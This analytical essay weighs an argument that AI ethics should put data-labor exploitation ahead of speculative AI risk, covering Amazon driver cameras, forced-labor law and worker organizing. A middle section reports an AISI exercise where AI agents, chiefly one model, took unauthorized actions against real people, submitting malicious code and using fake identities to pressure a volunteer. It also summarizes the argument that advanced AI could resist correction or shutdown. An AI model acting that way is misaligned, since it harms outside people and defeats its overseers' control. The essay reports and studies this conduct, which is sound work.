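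Williams cites the 500 million miles and the Hyundai deal in her case about Amazon drivers, but those miles came from other fleets. CNBC's *Senators question Amazon about using cameras to monitor delivery drivers* (2021) dates the first news of the Amazon cameras to February 2021, more than a year after the press release. Both examples therefore show only how Netradyne used data from truckers and other drivers before its cameras were in Amazon's vans.

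It's plausible that Amazon's footage was later used the same way. In June 2026 Netradyne (2026) reported more than 30 billion miles of driving data, sixty times the earlier total, and some of it very likely came from Amazon's vans. But the company presented that data as the foundation of its own fleet-safety product, which is close to the purpose drivers already knew about. There is no documentation of whether any of it went into maps for self-driving cars. Williams and Miceli wrote in 2023 that Netradyne was "suspected" of this, but Williams made the claim without that qualification in the op-ed, which she wrote alone.

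Amazon's contract with Netradyne could settle part of this. S&P Global reported that senators asked in 2021 whether Amazon owned the video. According to the Noema essay, the drivers' consent form was too vague to show what the recordings were for.

Companies are already turning recordings of people at work into an AI product, whether or not Netradyne does so with Amazon's. Nauto, which sells cameras that film both the road and the driver, has agreed to merge with Nexar, whose cameras film the road. Nauto says the combined company will record 300 million miles of driving a month and offer the recordings to developers of autonomous systems. GamesBeat's *How Nauto and Nexar are focused on real-world driving intelligence* describes the result as a dataset for "physical AI", meaning AI that operates machines in the real world.

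Williams's inference that drivers who supply valuable data are doing an unpaid job is weaker. She says Hyundai admitted it could not afford enough surveyors and cars. In Autocar Professional's account, Hyundai mentions only the cost of equipping mapping vehicles, although someone would presumably have to drive them. More importantly, a surveyor's wage pays for hours spent surveying, whereas an Amazon driver would drive the same streets for the same hours if the camera were switched off. The mapping makes her work more valuable without adding to it. She may still deserve a share of that value, as an actor may deserve more when a studio reuses a recording.

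### When is it forced labor?

Convention 29 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, was adopted in 1930 and defines forced labor as work or service that someone exacts under threat of a penalty and that the worker has not offered voluntarily. The United States has not ratified the convention, so an American court would turn to federal law. Under 18 USC 1589, it is a crime to knowingly obtain someone's labor through force, abuse of the legal process, or serious harm or threats of it. Financial harm counts as serious if it would make a reasonable person in the same circumstances keep working.

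Fraud is not on that list but appears in another statute, 22 USC 7102, which defines severe forms of human trafficking. These include obtaining a person for labor through force, fraud or coercion, but only for the purpose of slavery, debt bondage or similar servitude. Williams refers to Homeland Security guidelines and writes that "invisible jobs" that benefit employers are forced labor by fraud and already illegal. She seems to have kept the definition's reference to fraud but left out the required purpose.

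An Amazon driver has the strongest argument that she was forced to work by threats, since she had to accept the camera or lose her job. Courts would probably not treat losing a job as serious harm, because otherwise almost any workplace rule could become a crime. The answer might change if a manager threatened to have a migrant driver deported. The argument is also weaker because the threat was about accepting the camera, and drivers could not have been threatened into making maps that, on Williams's account, nobody told them about.

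Prison phone calls are harder to count as forced labor. Williams writes that Amazon gives prisons free technology to monitor calls and then uses the calls to build AI. The op-ed offers no evidence for this. Even if it's true, families call to talk to each other, and they would say much the same things if nobody recorded them, so a court would struggle to call this labor. Prisoners who had to label data for a private company or lose privileges would have a much better claim under the ILO convention, which exempts prison labor only if a public authority supervises the work and does not hand the prisoners over to private companies. The Thirteenth Amendment is more permissive because, as Williams points out, it allows forced labor as punishment for a crime.

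A child often can't refuse to use a school app, and a young child can't give meaningful consent. But this case also lacks labor, because pupils normally do schoolwork for their own education. An app whose exercises taught nothing and only labeled a company's data would look much more like child labor. Williams wants child labor laws updated to ban the use of children as zombie trainers, which suggests she doubts the present laws cover it.

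reCAPTCHA asks website visitors to prove that they are human, for example by picking out the traffic lights in a photograph. Williams and Miceli object that the answers train AI. This is real labor, and people elsewhere are paid to do this kind of labeling. But the only penalty for refusing is losing access to the website. That is just a nuisance, unless the website is the only place to apply for something like unemployment benefits.

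Paid data workers may have the strongest claim to be called forced laborers. Mpedi and Marwala (2025), in *Digital Shadows*, describe "digital forced labour" among labelers and moderators, in which the coercion is more often economic than physical. But poverty alone is not a threat from an employer, and if it were, most badly paid work would be forced. Kenyan moderators have a more specific case. According to the Pulitzer Center, a group of them sued Sama and Meta in late 2023, citing Kenya's law against forced labor. To win on that point, they will probably have to show what the company threatened, or what it concealed when it hired them.

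### Privacy or payment

Many drivers and their supporters describe the cameras as a privacy violation. Henry Search, a driver in Washington State, called them an "invasion of privacy" in an interview that NDTV published. This description is easier to support than forced labor because a driver doesn't have to prove that she did any extra work. It also covers recordings that nobody can sell, such as a yawn. But the usual remedy is consent, which brings the driver no money and means little when the alternative is losing the job.

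Williams and Miceli prefer to treat data as labor. They want companies to explain how they use people's data, and people to be able to seek fair compensation and opt in or out. For drivers, the sums might be modest. If a mapmaker paid one cent per mile, a driver who covered 100 miles a day for 250 days would receive $250 a year, and 500 million miles would cost the mapmaker $5 million. The real price could be much higher or lower. Just Auto noted that Hyundai did not disclose how much it invested. Access to the data was also only part of what Hyundai bought.

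A driver would probably benefit more from a right to refuse any use of her footage beyond safety, without losing her job, than from the $250. That right would also give her something to bargain with if a mapmaker did want the footage. Payment makes even less sense for a reCAPTCHA user, whose ten seconds are worth two cents at the federal minimum wage.

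## Should labor exploitation come before speculative AI risk?

The evidence on drivers and data workers gives good reason to improve their pay and conditions. The Noema essay goes further and puts their exploitation at the center of AI ethics. Williams and colleagues don't number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems depend on exploited labor. (Stated)
2. The harm to these workers is grave and is happening now. (Stated)
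3. Superintelligent machines with their own agency are "far from reality". (Stated)
4. Talk of such machines distracts the public from holding companies accountable. (Stated)
5. Ending the exploitation would slow the spread of harmful AI. (Stated)
6. AI ethics should give priority to harm that is grave, present and neglected, especially if reducing it also reduces other harms. (Supplied)
7. So ending labor exploitation belongs at the center of AI ethics. (Stated)

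Someone could reject the essay's claims about superintelligent machines and still accept its conclusion, since AI ethicists could concentrate on labor while others worked on controlling future systems. Those claims matter for the stronger position that labor should come before speculative risk, meaning harm expected from future AI systems more capable than today's.

### Agency without sentience

Within a few sentences, the essay goes from machines with "agency and decision-making power" to "nonexistent sentient machines". Sentience is the capacity to feel, while agency here means the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without feeling anything. If the Google engineer was wrong about his chatbot's feelings, his mistake is not evidence about what later systems can do.

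*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the usual argument about loss of control, which does not mention feelings. People struggle to specify exactly what they want from a machine. Whatever its goal, a machine is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and acquires resources. A machine much more capable than its makers might therefore resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off. The paper also describes a simpler danger. Someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and the AI would need neither sentience nor superintelligence.

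"Far from reality" was easier to defend in October 2022 than it is now. METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models on tasks that it rates by how long people took to do them. In its original results, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then added much longer tasks and found that progress on some kinds of work was still exponential.

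The same models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results count against calling the models superintelligent in every area, but a program that can work through a long task unsupervised clearly has some agency.

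In a case from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took almost all of these actions. In the worst incident, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

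Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. AISI had switched off some of the safety filters that public users get, and it can't yet say how likely such behavior is outside tests. But this is an observed failure of control, and it didn't require the model to have feelings or superintelligence.

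### Are all AI harms deliberate?

Williams and Miceli wrote in 2023 that any harm AI causes, present or future, is "a direct result of deliberate human decisions". The AISI case is a good test of this claim because people made many of the decisions behind it. AISI deliberately gave the models open internet access and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no legitimate solution.

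But a mistake is not a deliberate decision, and nobody told the model to deceive anyone. In some runs, it also went out of bounds even though it had the information to solve the task properly. So Williams and Miceli's statement is false if taken literally.

They could reply that people built the model, chose to test it and set up the test badly. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its defenders say that AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so society can work on those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues answer that almost any technological harm involves a human failing if traced back far enough, so the claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone find the failing that matters. AISI's investigators had to study how the model behaves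 to learn what had gone wrong, which is the kind of research the argument implies is unnecessary.

Williams and Miceli seem to want to stop companies from blaming the technology for their own choices. They don't need to show that the harm was deliberate, because the law also holds people responsible for negligence. Probably nobody at Amazon intended to route Johnny's van into a wildfire, but that does not excuse the company. Negligence will matter more as models do longer tasks without supervision, which is one reason AISI (2026) gives for studying such failures.

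### Does talk of future machines distract people?

The distraction claim is that attention to speculative risk reduces attention to present harm, or accountability for it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

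The stories about survival raised participants' estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

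This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the AI safety side, goes too far in saying that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true".

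Hoes and Gilardi highlight bias, misinformation and job losses as immediate harms, not the treatment of people who label data. If most participants had never heard of those workers, headlines could not have reduced their concern for them. The Noema essay also criticized stories of sentient chatbots, which may affect readers differently from warnings of extinction. And participants can rate every risk highly, whereas editors have limited front-page space and must choose which risks to put there.

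The extinction debate did not keep exploited AI workers out of the news in 2023, though they might have received more coverage without it. Leading scientists and executives signed a well-known statement about the risk of extinction from AI that May. Four months later, Williams and Miceli wrote that labor exploitation in AI supply chains had received significant press attention that year. The two subjects gained attention together, perhaps because ChatGPT had made AI newsworthy.

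Funding and lawmaking are harder to judge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle whether existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of this distraction in American politics. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check these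 examples.

The examples are also limited because none of them is about data workers. A legislature can pass many laws on deepfakes and still ignore the moderators in Nairobi. It would be more informative to compare the money and committee time spent on AI labor conditions before and after 2023, and to consider what else could explain any change.

### Can present harms crowd out larger ones?

Some safety advocates have the opposite worry. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The title means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention.

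In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put a 5 percent probability on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction. Even if that estimate is fifty times too high, a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. This is a serious objection to the premise supplied for the Noema argument, that present harm takes priority, because a harm that is already happening is more certain but not larger.

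The calculation is not enough to decide how to spend the next dollar, though. A legislator knows how to make a company pay for a driver's training time, and can check afterward whether it did. It is much less clear which research would reduce the chance of extinction, or by how much. If a tiny chance of an enormous disaster always came first, people would never get around to addressing present injustices. Much of the work doesn't compete anyway, since a wage inspector and a researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior have different skills and usually different employers. The two causes compete mainly when a foundation divides its budget or a legislature sets its agenda.

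The public seems less concerned about speculative risk than about immediate harms. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments already considered immediate harms more likely than speculative ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. Safety advocates therefore have a practical reason to talk about work. That wouldn't necessarily help Williams's cause, because people who fear for their own jobs may not think much about data labelers in Kenya.

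### Would better pay slow harmful AI?

If better conditions for workers also slowed dangerous technology, Williams and her co-authors would have an answer to safety advocates. Whether better conditions would slow it depends on data work's share of the cost of AI, and a rough calculation shows how much that share matters.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for generative AI funding in 2023. If 1 percent of that, $252 million, had paid for data work at $2 an hour, raising the wage to $10 would have added about $1 billion, or 4 percent of the total. Few developers would have changed their plans over that. If the share had been 20 percent, the same raise would have added about $20 billion, and many projects would have become unaffordable.

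The real share is probably closer to the low figure for the systems that most worry safety advocates, because they need so much computing. The essay mentions that labeling companies were raising tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is small for AI investment. The share may have grown since then as developers have hired more expensive specialists. But those specialists don't earn poverty wages, so raising the lowest wages would cost even less in comparison.

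If data work is a small part of the budget, the argument that better pay would slow AI fails, but the case for better pay becomes stronger. A company that could quintuple its labelers' wages for 4 percent of its budget can't plausibly say it can't afford to. Labelers may still be able to slow a project by all stopping work at once, because the developer may have to wait for its data, however little it was paying for it.

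Higher pay for drivers could speed up self-driving technology, the reverse of what the essay predicts, though drivers would still deserve the money. The more a driver costs, the more Amazon would save by replacing her with a self-driving van.

### Organizing across countries and pay grades

Williams and her co-authors propose that workers organize across borders as a remedy. They suggest that labelers in Argentina could learn from moderators in Kenya or from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They praise Turkopticon, a website where Mechanical Turk workers rate the clients who hire them. They also mention Amazon drivers in Japan who quit over "impossible routes" planned by software, a complaint very similar to those of American drivers.

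Another reason to organize internationally is that if labelers in only one country win higher pay, a client can send the work to another. This is harder if workers in both countries make the same demand. But organizing them is difficult, because they may never meet or share a language, and often don't know who the client is.

The essay also calls for solidarity between highly paid tech employees and low-wage workers. Engineers can speak more freely than drivers because companies hesitate to lose someone a competitor would hire at once. Its example is the Alphabet Workers Union, which includes well-paid Google employees in Silicon Valley and low-wage contractors elsewhere.

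Their main story is about Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, designers at Amazon's Seattle headquarters who helped found Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. In 2019, more than 8,700 Amazon workers signed the group's open letter asking the company for a climate plan. By the group's count, over 3,000 later walked out in support of a global climate strike. Amazon pledged to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. The two women say the company also disciplined them and threatened to fire them.

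Early in the pandemic, another member of the group invited corporate employees to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions. Amazon fired Cunningham and Costa within hours. The NLRB found the firings illegal, and Amazon settled with both women for undisclosed sums.

Williams and her co-authors take this as proof that executives fear solidarity between well-paid and badly paid workers more than anything else. The timing suggests that the invitation mattered. But Amazon had already threatened to fire the two over their climate activism, so the invitation may have been the trigger without being the only reason. The case also shows that a good salary gives an organizer only limited protection. That protection has probably weakened since, as Amazon was laying off corporate staff by October 2025.

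Worker organizing has brought modest results since the essay appeared, mostly within single countries. The Kenyan moderators are still fighting Meta in court, and the Battle-Tested Strategies drivers got a settlement worth two weeks' pay. Neither case tests the essay's proposal well, because the main action in each was local. A better test would be a strike or contract covering labelers in several countries who work for the same client.

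### Testing AI before release

Williams and safety advocates agree on more than the Noema essay suggests. In an op-ed for Visible Magazine, she writes that a federal regulator should test and approve AI systems, as regulators already do with new medicines. Many people who worry about losing control of AI want something similar. Williams is thinking mainly of biased algorithms in prisons, policing and schools, while AISI tests for abilities such as hacking, but one regulator could require both kinds of test.

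They also share a concern about power. The Noema essay warns that a few corporations are accumulating it on a probably unprecedented scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three AI risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Their answers varied widely, but weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, and the centralization of power came second, with 23.5 percent. The experts thus ranked one of Williams's concerns just behind the kind of danger that safety advocates emphasize.

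Requiring approval would probably slow harmful systems more reliably than raising wages, because a regulator could refuse to let a company release one. Approval alone would do little for labelers, since testing a system doesn't reveal what they were paid. But the regulator could require each developer to report who labeled its data, through which contractors, and for how much an hour.
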